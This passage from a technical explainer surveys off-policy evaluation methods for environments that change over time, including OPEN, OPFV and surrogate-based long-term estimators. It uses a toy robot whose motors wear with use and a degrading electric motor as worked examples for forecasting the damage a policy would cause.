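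The method's main limitation, stated in the paper, is its assumption that past actions do not affect how the environment changes. It also assumes that performance changes smoothly. In the later paper that introduced the toy robot, Chandak and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails. In environments that wore down through use, Prognosticator tracked the change better than weighted importance sampling, which ignores it. However, it predicted future performance less accurately than OPEN, their method for change caused by the policy.

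A more recent estimator, OPFV, uses patterns that repeat. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, divide the expected reward into two parts:

q(x, t, a) = g(x, φ(t), a) + h(x, t, a)

Here x describes the user, t is the time, a is the action and φ(t) is a recurring feature of the time, such as the season or the day of the week. To forecast a policy's value next winter, OPFV gives the records from past winters an additional weight. If a quarter of the log comes from winter, this weight is four for winter records and zero for the others. The weighted records are used to estimate the seasonal part, g, and a regression model estimates whatever else has changed, h. Dividing time more finely reduces the bias but leaves fewer matching records, which increases the noise.

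In a synthetic test, the researchers used 1,000 records from one year to forecast a policy's value in each of the next year's eight seasons. OPFV's forecasts followed the seasonal changes, while Prognosticator's were far off in some seasons. When the season had little effect on the reward, all the methods performed about equally well.

Another experiment used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, to train policies on one month and evaluate them on the next. The reward was the time watched divided by the video's length. OPFV's policies averaged a reward of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for a simple regression method. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.31, so OPFV's advantage is uncertain.

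These figures are also off-policy estimates. No user in the second month received recommendations from the new policies, so the test data don't include any change in taste that those policies would have caused. The formula can't represent such a change either, because the reward depends on the user, the time and the current action, but not on what the policy showed earlier. Shimizu and colleagues mention policy-caused change only as the subject of other work.

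OPFV would not help with the toy robot. Data from past Mondays is of little use for predicting future Mondays if the motors were less worn then, so the regression model would have to account for the decline. The synthetic test used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and cannot extend a trend beyond the times in its training data. Its forecast would stay near the last logged level, about 7.9, which is further from the true value of 5.4 than the 7.1 predicted by extending the decline.

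All of these forecasts use time as a stand-in for the cause of the change. The robot's log shows about 20 runs over 100 days, so either time or running could explain the 18 percent loss. The target policy would make about 80 runs over the next 100 days. An analyst who measured the decline per run instead of per day would find a loss of 1 percent each time and forecast 5.4 correctly, but would first have to know, or work out from the log, that running causes the wear.

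## Predicting the damage a policy would do before it is deployed

If the toy robot switched from running on 20 percent of days to running on 80 percent, its motors would wear four times as fast. Extending the decline in its log would therefore overestimate what it would earn. Chandak and colleagues developed a method called OPEN, short for off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains, that can estimate the faster decline from the same log. Like importance sampling, it requires no model of the motors, and the analyst doesn't need to know that running wears them.

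OPEN first estimates how the target policy would have scored in each logged episode. It then fits a rule for how that score would change from one episode to the next if the target policy were running, and applies the rule repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

### What has to stay the same

If an environment could change in any way at all, its past would be no guide to its future. OPEN therefore assumes that the environment may change but the way it changes does not. Let π be the target policy and π′ the policy running in episode i. For every environment m in which π's performance is j, the assumption is that

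Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Mᵢ = m; π′) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Jᵢ(π) = j; π′)

The left side is a prediction made with full knowledge of the environment, and the right side is a prediction made knowing only how well π would perform in it today. The two must agree, so π's present performance and the policy now running together determine the distribution of π's next performance.

The toy robot satisfies this assumption. The target policy's performance is 9.6 times the motors' remaining capacity, so anyone who knows the performance also knows the wear. If the policy now running chooses to run with probability p, then on average

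Jᵢ₊₁ = (1 − 0.01p) · Jᵢ

The factor, or slope, is 0.998 under the logging policy and 0.992 under the target policy. OPEN has to estimate the 0.992 from a log collected under the logging policy, when the motors declined more slowly.

The assumption fails when the same performance today can be followed by different performance later. The target policy might earn 7.68 today because the motors have lost 20 percent of their capacity, or because the motors are new but the floor is wet and will be dry tomorrow. A longer record may distinguish the two cases, since wear lowers performance gradually and a wet floor causes a sudden drop. Chandak and colleagues give the example of performance that follows a sine wave, where two successive values show whether it is about to rise or fall but a single value doesn't. In their experiments, OPEN therefore used many past episodes instead of one.

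A longer record of performance doesn't help predict damage if wear has no effect on performance until a part breaks. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a maintenance simulator with a milder version of this problem. Each machine has a visible condition and a hidden level of wear. Use increases the wear, and repairs only partly reduce it. A healthy machine with more hidden wear is more likely to degrade, and repairs become less effective as wear accumulates, so two machines in the same visible condition can have different prospects.

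Chandak and colleagues prefer to make a single assumption about performance, the quantity they want to predict, rather than the perhaps more natural assumptions about the wear itself. They argue that observations from past episodes often don't reveal a hidden condition such as wear, and that a forecast would still require a second assumption about how the condition affects performance.

### Correcting for two days at once

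Importance sampling estimates what the target policy would have scored on each logged day. For a new robot, this estimate, Ĵᵢ, is 40 after a run and 2 after a walk. The estimates decline by an average of only 0.2 percent a day over the log, because the logging policy caused the wear.

To find out how the motors would have changed under the target policy, OPEN also multiplies each estimate by the importance weight of the day before. A run on the first day is four times as likely under the target policy, so the worn motors that follow it should count four times. The table shows the calculation for a new robot's first two days:

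| Logged actions | Probability | Estimate for day 2 | Estimate × day-1 weight | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 4% | 39.60 | 158.40 | 6.336 |
| Run, walk | 16% | 1.98 | 7.92 | 1.267 |
| Walk, run | 16% | 40.00 | 10.00 | 1.600 |
| Walk, walk | 64% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.320 |

The contributions add up to 9.523, exactly what the target policy would earn on the second day if it had also acted on the first. This total is 0.8 percent below 9.6. Without the day-1 weight, the average would be 9.581, a decline of only 0.2 percent.

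Theorem 1 of the paper states that this works in general:

E_π[Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j] = E_β[ρᵢ · Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ = m]

The left side is the target policy's expected next performance if it is running now. The right side is an average over data from the logging policy β, where ρᵢ is the weight of the entire episode i.

The proof begins by writing the target policy's expected next performance, given the environment Mᵢ, as a sum over everything that could happen:

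Σ Pr(h | Mᵢ; π) · Pr(m′ | h, Mᵢ) · Pr(h′ | m′; π) · g(h′)

Here h is a possible record of episode i, m′ is a possible next environment, h′ is a possible record of episode i + 1, and g(h′) is its return. The middle factor does not depend on π. A day of running wears the motors by the same amount whichever policy chose to run. The other two probabilities do depend on the policy, and importance weights convert them, since

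Pr(h | Mᵢ; π) = ρ(h) · Pr(h | Mᵢ; β)

and the same holds for h′. After both substitutions, the sum is the average of ρᵢ · ρᵢ₊₁ · Gᵢ₊₁ under the logging policy. The last two factors, ρᵢ₊₁ · Gᵢ₊₁, are the importance-sampling estimate Ĵᵢ₊₁.

This average still depends on Mᵢ, which the analyst can't observe. Under the assumption about performance, the expected next performance is the same in every environment where π currently scores j, so the analyst doesn't need to know Mᵢ. Like all importance sampling, the conversion also requires support.

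If the policy has no influence on how the environment changes, the weight of the earlier episode averages 1 and only adds noise, so an analyst who knows this can leave it out. If the next environment depends directly on what happened in several earlier episodes, one extra weight is not enough. For example, if users leave after three similar days in a row, each of those days needs its own weight unless the environment's present condition already reflects them.

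The assumption about performance greatly reduces the noise in the estimate. Without it, estimating the effects of 100 days of wear requires multiplying 100 weights, and the average square of the product is about 10⁵¹. OPEN multiplies the weights of only two neighbouring days, which gives an average square of about 10.6.

### Why ordinary regression predicts a collapse

Theorem 1 provides a target for a regression. If an analyst knew the target policy's true performance on every logged day, they could plot the corrected estimate for the next day against it and fit a line whose slope would be the rate of decline. Noise in the next day's estimate would make the slope less precise but would not bias it. However, the analyst has only an estimate of each day's performance, and noise in that estimate does bias the slope.

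Suppose a policy's performance is 8 today and will be 7.92 tomorrow, a true slope of 0.99. Today's estimate is either 6 too high or 6 too low, with equal probability, so it is 14 or 2. Tomorrow's value averages 7.92 in both cases. The best line through zero then has a slope of

(14 × 7.92 + 2 × 7.92) / (14² + 2²) = 126.72 / 200 ≈ 0.63

The errors cancel out in the numerator, where one is positive and the other negative. They do not cancel in the denominator, because squares are always positive. In general, when the errors in the two days' values are unrelated, the fitted slope approaches

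true slope × (mean squared performance) / (mean squared performance + noise variance)

which here is 0.99 × 64 / (64 + 36), again about 0.63. Repeated use of this slope turns a slow decline into a collapse. Starting from 8, the forecast is 0.8 after five days and below 0.1 after ten, when the true values are 7.6 and 7.2.

Chandak and colleagues derive this formula by treating the errors in the two days' values as uncorrelated. In their regression the errors are partly correlated, because the weight ρᵢ enters both today's estimate and the corrected value for tomorrow. For the toy robot, this makes the bias smaller than the formula predicts. With a long enough log, the fitted slope would be about 0.953 instead of the true 0.992. The error is still serious, because at the fitted slope the target policy's performance would halve in two weeks instead of about twelve.

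### An earlier estimate as an instrument

Statisticians deal with this kind of bias by using an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is another quantity that is correlated with the noisy input but not with the noise in it. OPEN's basic version uses yesterday's performance estimate as an instrument for today's.

The fit has two stages. The analyst first fits a line that predicts today's estimate from yesterday's, which removes much of the noise. They then fit the corrected value for tomorrow to this prediction instead of to the raw estimate. When both relationships are straight lines through zero, the two stages reduce to a single ratio:

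θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ · ρᵢĴᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ · Ĵᵢ

The denominator is now the product of estimates from two different days instead of the square of one estimate. In the example with errors of 6 in either direction, suppose that yesterday's performance was also about 8. The square of one estimate averages 100, but the product of the two days' estimates averages 64 because their errors are unrelated. The numerator averages 8 × 7.92 = 63.36, which gives the correct slope of 0.99.

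Theorem 2 shows that yesterday's estimate is a valid instrument, even though a run yesterday wears the motors and so lowers today's performance. For any given condition of the motors, today's estimate is right on average, whatever happened yesterday. Yesterday's estimate therefore contains information about today's performance but not about the error in today's estimate.

The method also requires yesterday's and today's estimates to be correlated. By Theorem 3, if this condition and the earlier ones hold and both relationships are linear, the fitted slope converges to the true slope as the log grows.

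### Weighting errors instead of outcomes

The instrument removes the bias, but the corrected values are still very noisy. In the two-day example they range from 0.5 to 158.4, although the robot's actual returns are all between 7.92 and 10. OPEN reduces this noise by predicting the actual return and using the weights to decide how much each prediction error counts. The second stage then minimises

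Σ ρᵢρᵢ₊₁ · (θ · X̄ᵢ − Gᵢ₊₁)²

where X̄ᵢ is the first stage's prediction of today's performance. Two successive runs count 16 times as much as they would without weights, but the value that the line has to fit is an ordinary 9.90 instead of 158.4. The first stage uses the weight of a single day in the same way. Theorem 4 gives this version the same guarantee of convergence as the previous one.

For the toy robot, with one past estimate as the instrument and a log of 100 days, weighting reduces the slope's standard error from about 0.5 to 0.08. That is still far too large, because the logging and target policies' slopes differ by only 0.006. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take a fleet of about 1,700 robots, which is large but far smaller than 10⁵¹.

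An error of 0.002 in the slope, in either direction, would not change the owner's decision. After 100 logged days the target policy's performance is 7.86, and with the correct slope of 0.992 the forecast for the next 100 days averages 5.4. Slopes of 0.990 and 0.994 give averages of 5.0 and 5.9. All three averages are below the 6.2 that the logging policy would earn, so the owner would keep the logging policy.

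Chandak and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. They found that a raw importance-sampling estimate was too noisy to be a good instrument, so they used two other quantities from each past episode. One is the return that the logging policy earned, which often rises or falls with the target policy's performance. The other is a weighted estimate of the target policy's performance, scaled by the average of the weights seen so far. Their forecast for each episode uses several hundred previous ones (the appendix gives 400 in one place and 300 in another). The theorems cover only a single past episode, so the tested version goes beyond what the paper proves.

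### The experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the toy robot and their three other simulated problems: the hill-climbing car, which wears with use; the diabetes patient, whose body changes regardless of treatment; and the air ambulances, which combine both kinds of change. In each, a logging policy ran for 2,000 episodes, and each method predicted the target policy's average performance over the next 200. To get the true answer, they copied the simulator as it was at the end of the log, ran the target policy in 30 possible futures and averaged the results. They repeated the test 30 times for each method and each rate of change.

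For the toy robot, the logging policy mostly walked and the target policy mostly ran. In the other environments, the target policy was close to the best one for an unchanging environment, and the logging policy was an even mixture of that policy and random actions. This mixture keeps the weight of any single action below 2, but the car can make up to 30 decisions in an episode, so an episode's weight could in principle approach a billion, and the product of two such weights could approach 10¹⁸.

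The comparison methods were weighted importance sampling, the same calculation using only the most recent 400 episodes, and a version of the Prognosticator, which assumes that the policy does not influence the trend.

In an illustrative run with the toy robot, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the target policy took over, although the log contained no such acceleration. In the environments where the policy caused change, ordinary weighted importance sampling became more biased as the environment changed faster. The Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN generally had the smallest bias.

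Lower bias did not always mean a more accurate forecast. The researchers measured bias by averaging the predictions from all 30 trials, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Mean squared error, which also includes the variation between trials, is more relevant to an operator, who has only one log and can't average this way. When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's mean squared error was sometimes high because its forecasts varied widely.

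OPEN also did better than the Prognosticator in the diabetes simulator, where all the change came from outside and the extra weight was unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the smooth waves the Prognosticator uses to describe the trend. With too few waves, it missed the trend, and with too many, it fitted the noise and extrapolated badly. They chose the number of waves by comparing results across several settings, which an operator couldn't do without access to the future. OPEN's results depended less on its main setting, the number of past episodes.

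The car and ambulance tests suit OPEN's assumption because the vehicles lose power gradually through use. The diabetes simulator is a harder test because it models a patient's body minute by minute with nonlinear equations, and the researchers didn't know in advance what pattern a policy's performance would follow. None of the environments included damage that stays hidden and then suddenly causes a breakdown. Chandak and colleagues say the assumption fails in that case.

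### From a forecast to the cause of the decline

A forecast of declining performance doesn't by itself show that the policy is causing the decline. This is clearest when the target policy is the one that collected the data. Every importance weight is then 1, so the corrections have no effect and OPEN continues the observed trend. If the performance of a robot that always runs has been falling 1 percent a day, OPEN forecasts the same decline whether the cause is running or corrosion. Chandak and colleagues see no need to separate the two causes in this case, because the forecast is for the same policy. But the robot's owner needs to know whether a different policy would slow the decline.

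Comparing forecasts for two policies from the same log can help separate the damage a policy causes from damage that would happen anyway. If corrosion alone reduced the motors' capacity by 0.2 percent a day, both the 20 percent and the 80 percent policy would have a slope of 0.998. But the 80 percent policy's slope is 0.992, so choosing it would reduce capacity by an additional 0.6 percent a day. This comparison is impossible if the log contains only runs, because it then has no data on walking.

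A difference in slopes can still mislead if an outside change affects some actions more than others. Suppose the floors become more slippery each day, which slows a running robot but not a walking one. The forecast for a policy that often runs would fall faster, even though the policy harms nothing. The owner can avoid this error by testing both futures with the same policy, as in the definition of damage.

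The proof of Theorem 1 allows this, because its two weights don't have to belong to the same policy. The weight for episode i can describe the policy that would be running, π′, while the weight for episode i + 1 describes a fixed test policy, μ:

E_π′[Jᵢ₊₁(μ) | Mᵢ] = E_β[ρᵢ(π′) · ρᵢ₊₁(μ) · Gᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ]

Chandak and colleagues define this more general forecast but concentrate on the case where both policies are the target. Suppose the test policy for the toy robot is to always walk. It would earn 5.36 a day after another 100 days of the logging policy, but 2.93 after 100 days of the 80 percent policy. The predicted damage, relative to the logging policy, is therefore 2.43 a day. On the slippery floor, the predicted damage would be zero because a walking robot would earn the same after either policy.

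### How far to trust a forecast

OPEN gives a single number with no confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues consider it irresponsible to use the method as it stands where safety is at stake. They describe a hard choice between OPEN, which allows for a changing environment, and older methods, which provide intervals but assume the environment stays the same. The owner of a fleet could estimate the noise in OPEN's forecast by repeating the calculation on random subsets of robots, but this would not reveal a failure of the assumption about performance.

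The instrument can also make the forecast unstable. The estimated slope is a ratio whose denominator is close to zero if yesterday's estimate is only weakly related to today's. Suppose the numerator is 9.9 and the denominator should be 10, but chance moves it by 5. The slope then becomes 1.98 or 0.66 instead of 0.99. If a forecast applies the slope 200 times, even a much smaller error can change the result completely. When the fitted line doesn't have to pass through zero, the problem is worst for slow wear, because only variation in performance then helps to determine the slope, and slow wear produces little variation.

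A longer log from one machine helps less than Theorem 3 implies. The theorem's proof divides by the average product of successive estimates, which must stay away from zero as the log grows. For a robot that wears out completely, this average shrinks towards zero because later days have smaller returns and contribute less to the sums. Under the 20 percent policy, even an endless log from one toy robot would determine the slope only about as well as 500 days from a robot in constant condition, with a standard error of about 0.04 for the simplest weighted version. Adding logs from more robots would reduce this error.

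The target policy would also wear the motors far more than the logging policy has, so the forecast extends to conditions that the log doesn't cover. OPEN assumes that the loss per run would stay at 1 percent, so its forecast would be too high if worn bearings made each later run more damaging.

### Later methods

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) address the lack of confidence intervals, though for an easier problem, in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*. They mainly aim to estimate how well a policy would perform now. They assume that rewards change at known times and stay constant in between, and that the analyst has plenty of old data but little from the current period.

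Their method uses the old data to predict the reward for each action, then adjusts the prediction to fit the new data:

adjusted prediction = b₁ + b₂ · old prediction

Importance weights correct the remaining errors. For the toy robot, data from its first days predict 10 for running and 8 for walking. Once the motors have lost 18 percent of their capacity, a small amount of new data is enough to set b₁ near 0 and b₂ near 0.82, which lowers the predictions to 8.2 and 6.6. The old data can therefore reduce noise without keeping the predictions at their outdated level. Simply pooling even a few recent periods, by contrast, can introduce so much bias that the confidence interval is invalid.

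For the toy robot, such an interval would be centred near 7.86, the target policy's performance on the day after the log ends. It would not predict performance over the following 100 days, because the method does not model how the policy would change the motors. The method could still improve OPEN's first step. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a doubly robust version of OPEN, which combines a reward model with importance weights, might have lower variance. For a new toy robot, a model that predicts 9.5 for running and 8.2 for walking lowers the variance of a one-day estimate from 231 to less than 1. The adjustment by Liu and colleagues would keep such a model accurate as the motors wear.

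Shimizu and colleagues criticise OPEN for relying on two stages, as the Prognosticator does. They are right that the first stage is noisy when each period contains few records, and that its errors affect the extrapolation in the second. The Prognosticator also relies on time alone to predict the trend, but this weakness applies less to OPEN, which predicts performance from earlier performance. Shimizu and colleagues' own method, OPFV, cannot replace OPEN when the concern is wear, because it cannot represent change caused by a new policy.

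Other recent work on changing environments also treats the change as a function of time. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) trains agents from logged data to cope with unknown offsets in their observations, such as a position sensor whose zero point drifts. It combines a general-purpose forecasting model with a model of how observations respond to actions. In one test, the offset changed every 50 steps, regardless of what the agent did.

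Behdin and colleagues illustrate wear and tear with a pendulum whose joint rusts over time. Friction at the joint grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time, regardless of how much force the controller applies. The example shows why a controller that keeps learning can outperform one that stops, but a gentler controller would not preserve the joint. Testing a forecast of policy-caused damage would require friction that depends on the forces the controller applies.

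Performative reinforcement learning models the policy's influence, and the version by Rank and colleagues, in which the environment shifts gradually, is the closest to OPEN. But performative methods learn about that influence by deploying policies and collecting new data. According to Chen and Huang, the earlier methods in this field all rely on repeated retraining. A few trial deployments may be acceptable for a recommender whose users can return to their old habits, but the toy robot's owner would have to wear out motors to learn what OPEN tries to estimate from the existing log.

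## Forecasting damage that appears late or all at once

OPEN predicts a policy's performance from its past performance, so it can only forecast damage that affects the returns before the log ends. A health programme that annoys its users may not lose them until months later, and a motor may run at full power until it breaks. Forecasting this damage requires information besides past returns, such as early signs that a user will leave or measurements of the motor.

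### Early measurements as surrogates

A surrogate is an early measurement that predicts a late outcome. Operators use surrogates because waiting for the outcome takes too long. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. An analyst trains a model on historical data to predict the late outcome from the early measurements. The operator then runs the new policy briefly, and the analyst applies the model to the measurements from this trial.

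The method relies on a condition called surrogacy:

r ⊥ a | x, s

Here r is the late outcome, a the action, x the user's characteristics and s the early measurements. The action must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, so that among users with the same x and s, the late outcome does not depend on the action.

Frequent prompts can violate this condition. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, note that a new system of reminders may make people more active at first but later lead them to do less or drop out. Suppose a health programme has these results:

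| Policy | Active in week 1 | Enrolled after a year, if active in week 1 | Enrolled after a year, if inactive in week 1 | Enrolled after a year, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few prompts | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Frequent prompts | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |

If the historical data cover only the policy with few prompts, the model learns that 80 percent of active users stay and 30 percent of inactive ones do. When 80 percent of users are active in a one-week trial of frequent prompts, the model forecasts that 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 percent will stay. The operator expects enrolment to rise from 60 to 70 percent, but it falls to 42. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses this reversal as the "surrogate paradox". An action improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the action makes the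 outcome worse.

Measuring for longer makes surrogacy more plausible. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) tests this on data from a job-training programme, using employment in the following quarters as the surrogate. Surrogacy failed with two quarters of data, but a statistical test did not strongly reject it with six or more. But six quarters is a year and a half, and a harmful policy could do a lot of damage in that time.

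Early measurements are also less informative when the policy keeps acting after they are taken. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill point out that economists usually study interventions, such as job training, that have ended by the time anyone measures the surrogate. A toy robot that has run for ten days has 90.4 percent of its motor capacity left. Over the next 90 days it would earn about 651 by walking or 538 by running. Even a perfect measurement of its motors on day ten does not determine the late outcome, because that also depends on whether the robot then walks or runs.

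### Correcting for what the surrogate misses

Saito and colleagues' method, long-term off-policy evaluation or LOPE, divides the expected late outcome into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The early measurements explain g, while h is whatever else depends on the action. Surrogacy amounts to assuming that h is zero. LOPE instead estimates h with a regression model, ĥ, and uses importance weights for the rest. Its estimate is the average over the log of

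w(x, s) · (r − ĥ(x, a, s)) + ĥ(x, π)

where w(x, s) is the probability of the early measurements under the target policy divided by their probability under the logging policy, and ĥ(x, π) is the average of ĥ under the target policy.

Suppose the health programme has sent frequent prompts to a random 20 percent of its users and is considering sending them to everyone. Ordinary importance weights would be 5 for users with frequent prompts and 0 for the others, so most of the data would go unused. In the log, 64 percent of users are active in the first week, and under the target policy 80 percent would be. LOPE's weights are therefore much closer together, at 80/64 = 1.25 for active users and 20/36 = 0.56 for inactive ones.

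On their own, these weights give a forecast of 64 percent enrolment, which is too high because most active users in the log received few prompts. The log also shows that frequent prompts reduce enrolment by 30 percentage points among active users and by 20 among inactive ones. Including these differences in ĥ corrects the estimate to 42 percent. The model only has to correctly predict the difference in enrolment between actions for users with the same early measurements, not the level of enrolment. Saito and colleagues prove that LOPE is unbiased if either this condition or surrogacy holds.

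They tested LOPE on a music-streaming service, using several million historical records and a three-week experiment in May 2023 that assigned about four million users to one of three recommendation policies. The early measurements were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes in the first week, and the late outcome was streaming in the third. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
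|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates alone | 8.32 | 9.57 | 6.48 |
| Importance sampling | 8.47 | 9.74 | 6.61 |
| Doubly robust | 8.05 | 9.41 | 6.34 |
| LOPE | 7.00 | 8.62 | 5.72 |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and three weeks is too short to show whether the method can predict users leaving after a year. LOPE also assumes that early and late outcomes have the same distributions in the historical data and in the experiment. Saito and colleagues note that seasonal tastes could violate this assumption. A policy that gradually wears out its users' patience could also violate it.

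An accurate forecast still leaves the operator to decide how much the late outcome matters. Wu and colleagues propose choosing an action if

short-term effect + λ · long-term effect ≥ 0

where λ is the weight on the long term. Frequent prompts raise early activity by 20 points and reduce enrolment after a year by 18. An operator who weights the two equally would therefore still send them, and would stop only if λ were above about 1.11.

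### Policies with new actions

Like ordinary importance sampling, LOPE requires support, so it can't evaluate frequent prompts if nobody has ever sent them. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill address this case by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. A new action can then be evaluated as long as it leads to states that the historical data cover.

Their first method, SLEV, trains a function f to predict the full return G from the states in the first few steps, H. It minimises

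Σ w(H) · (f(H) − G)²

where w(H) gives more weight to historical records that resemble the new policy's early states. In the experiments, the method also worked well with equal weights.

One test used simulated HIV treatment lasting 200 steps of five days each. The historical data came from 70 policies that always gave at least one drug, but the 40 new policies could also give none. From short trials, SLEV predicted long-term return better than the comparison methods, including extrapolation from early rewards. Another task was to identify policies that would do worse than 90 percent of the historical ones. Only five of the 50 policies tested were this bad, so a method that never raised an alarm would have been right 90 percent of the time.

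A test with real batteries shows how strongly SLEV depends on its historical data. SLEV had to predict from a battery's first five cycles whether it would last more than 550. With 41 training batteries, it was right for 86.7 percent of the 83 test batteries. Without the training batteries that had lasted 700 cycles or more, its accuracy fell to 26.5 percent, well below chance. An operator worried about damage may have the opposite gap, a history with few badly damaged machines.

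Their second method, SLED, was right 74.6 percent of the time with either training set. It first learns from historical data how the state usually changes from one step to the next. It then adjusts a few parameters to fit the new policy's early data and simulates the remaining steps. SLED works if those parameters can describe how the new policy differs. Harm that begins only after the trial, such as a sudden loss of patience in the sixth month, could not affect the parameters.

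Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, replace surrogacy with a weaker condition:

E_new[future reward | τ] = E_old[future reward | τ]

Here τ is the record of early states and rewards. Two patients with the same early record must have the same expected future, whether they continue under the old policy or the new one. For example, a new drug may help more patients than the old one, but patients who have improved after five days do equally well from then on with either drug. Ordinary surrogacy would require them to do just as well if they stopped taking the drug.

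The estimate combines a prediction for new patients with a correction from old ones:

average of f(τ) over new patients + average of w(τ) · (G − f(τ)) over old patients

The function f predicts the return from the early record, and w(τ) is how much more likely that record is under the new policy than under the old one. If the condition holds, the estimate is unbiased when either f or w is correct.

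Nam, Nie and colleagues tested several versions of this estimator on simulated HIV treatment, with 2,500 patients under the old policy and 500 under the new one. After 20 of 200 steps, the reported errors were between 51 and 67, compared with 404 for extrapolating the average early reward. The paper labels these figures mean squared errors, but they look like plain errors. The new policy's true value was 404.87, so a forecast of zero would have a plain error of 404.87, close to the reported 404, and a squared error of about 164,000. Using the old policy's value of 337.01 as the forecast would have given a plain error of about 68. If the reported figures are plain errors, the best version was only moderately better than assuming that the new policy changed nothing.

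The results for simulated sepsis treatment were better. After two of 20 steps, the errors were 0.03 to 0.04, while the two policies' values differed by 0.17. LOPE's error was 0.14.

The toy robot violates the softer condition. Suppose the owner tries the policy that runs on 80 percent of days for ten days, and the historical data come from the policy that runs on 20 percent. Whatever the condition of the motors after the trial, the robot would earn about 12 percent more over the next 90 days under the old policy than under the new one, because the new policy keeps wearing the motors faster. A forecast based on the old policy's data is therefore about 12 percent too high.

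An early record cannot distinguish two policies if the difference between them has not yet appeared. Nam, Nie and colleagues give the example of two policies that pass through the same states until the last step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing. An observer would have to watch the whole episode to tell them apart.

### A motor that fails without warning

A similar problem arises when damage accumulates from the start but does not appear in the recorded data. In an appendix, Chandak and colleagues compare three patterns of performance. In the first two, performance either drifts smoothly, as when a user's interests change, or jumps between levels in a regular pattern. Both are predictable from past performance. In the third, an industrial motor degrades without affecting performance until it breaks, when performance collapses.

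Suppose this motor drives a conveyor belt that earns 100 a day, and the motor will break after 300 days. A log of the first 299 days shows a return of 100 every day. OPEN would estimate that performance does not change from day to day and forecast 100 indefinitely. More data from the same motor would only make the forecast look more certain. Logs from other motors run until they broke would show that such motors fail, but the returns alone would still not show how worn this one was.

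Engineers predict when a part will fail by measuring its condition directly, and they call this measurement a health indicator. A degradation model predicts how the indicator will change, and a failure threshold sets the level at which the part counts as broken. The predicted remaining life is the time until the indicator reaches the threshold. The threshold links the part's hidden condition to its performance, a link that a policy's returns don't provide.

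*From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of damage in the windings of a simulated electric motor. When the insulation between neighbouring turns of wire fails, current circulates through the short-circuited turns and heats them, which can damage more insulation. The paper's health indicator is the share of turns that have short-circuited. A program estimates it from the motor's currents and speed, so nobody has to open the motor.

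The simplest of their four degradation models fits a straight line to recent estimates. Remaining life is then

(threshold − current level) / daily increase

Suppose 4 percent of a motor's winding turns have short-circuited and the share rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. If the motor fails at 10 percent, it has (10 − 4)/0.02 = 300 days left. The estimate depends on that threshold as much as on the trend. If the motor actually fails at 8 percent, it has only 200 days left.

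Another of the models also estimates the uncertainty. After t days, the variance of the predicted level is

t · σ² + t² · σ_rate²

where σ is the random variation in the daily increase and σ_rate is the uncertainty about its average. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.005 percentage points. After 30 days the two terms are 0.075 and 0.0225, so random variation matters more. After 300 days they are 0.75 and 2.25, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the average rate. The predicted level is then 10 percent, give or take about 1.7 points. An operator deciding when to replace the motor also needs the probability that it stays below the threshold on every day until then, not just on the last one.

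A straight-line forecast underestimates future damage if heat makes the damage accelerate, and no trend can predict a sudden break if the indicator shows no earlier sign of it. Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski (2025), in *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications*, distinguish models derived from the physics of a process, models fitted to data and models based on expert knowledge. A physical model could represent the heating, but a model fitted to data needs examples of motors in which the heating has already happened.

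Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, express remaining life in the language of reinforcement learning. If each day of operation earns a reward of 1 until the part fails, the expected return is the remaining life:

V(s) = 1 + E[V(s′)]

Here s is the part's condition today, s′ is its condition tomorrow, and V is zero once the part has failed. This equation lets an analyst learn remaining life from partial records, without waiting for every machine to break. Yan and colleagues predict remaining life with a model that has no control actions. In a controlled machine, however, tomorrow's condition depends on the policy, so a remaining life learned under one policy may be wrong under another.

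### Remaining life under a new policy

Suppose the 300-day forecast comes from data under a policy that loads the motor heavily on 20 percent of days. A heavy day adds 0.06 percentage points of short-circuited turns and a normal day adds 0.01, for an average of 0.02. The operator now considers a policy with heavy loads on 80 percent of days:

| Share of heavy days | Average daily increase | Remaining life |
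|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 points | 600 days |
| 20% | 0.02 points | 300 days |
| 80% | 0.05 points | 120 days |

An analyst who extends the old trend would expect the motor to last 300 days, but it would break after 120. As with the toy robot, a correct forecast depends on how much damage each kind of day does. The analyst can estimate this only from a log that includes both kinds of day and repeated measurements of the windings.

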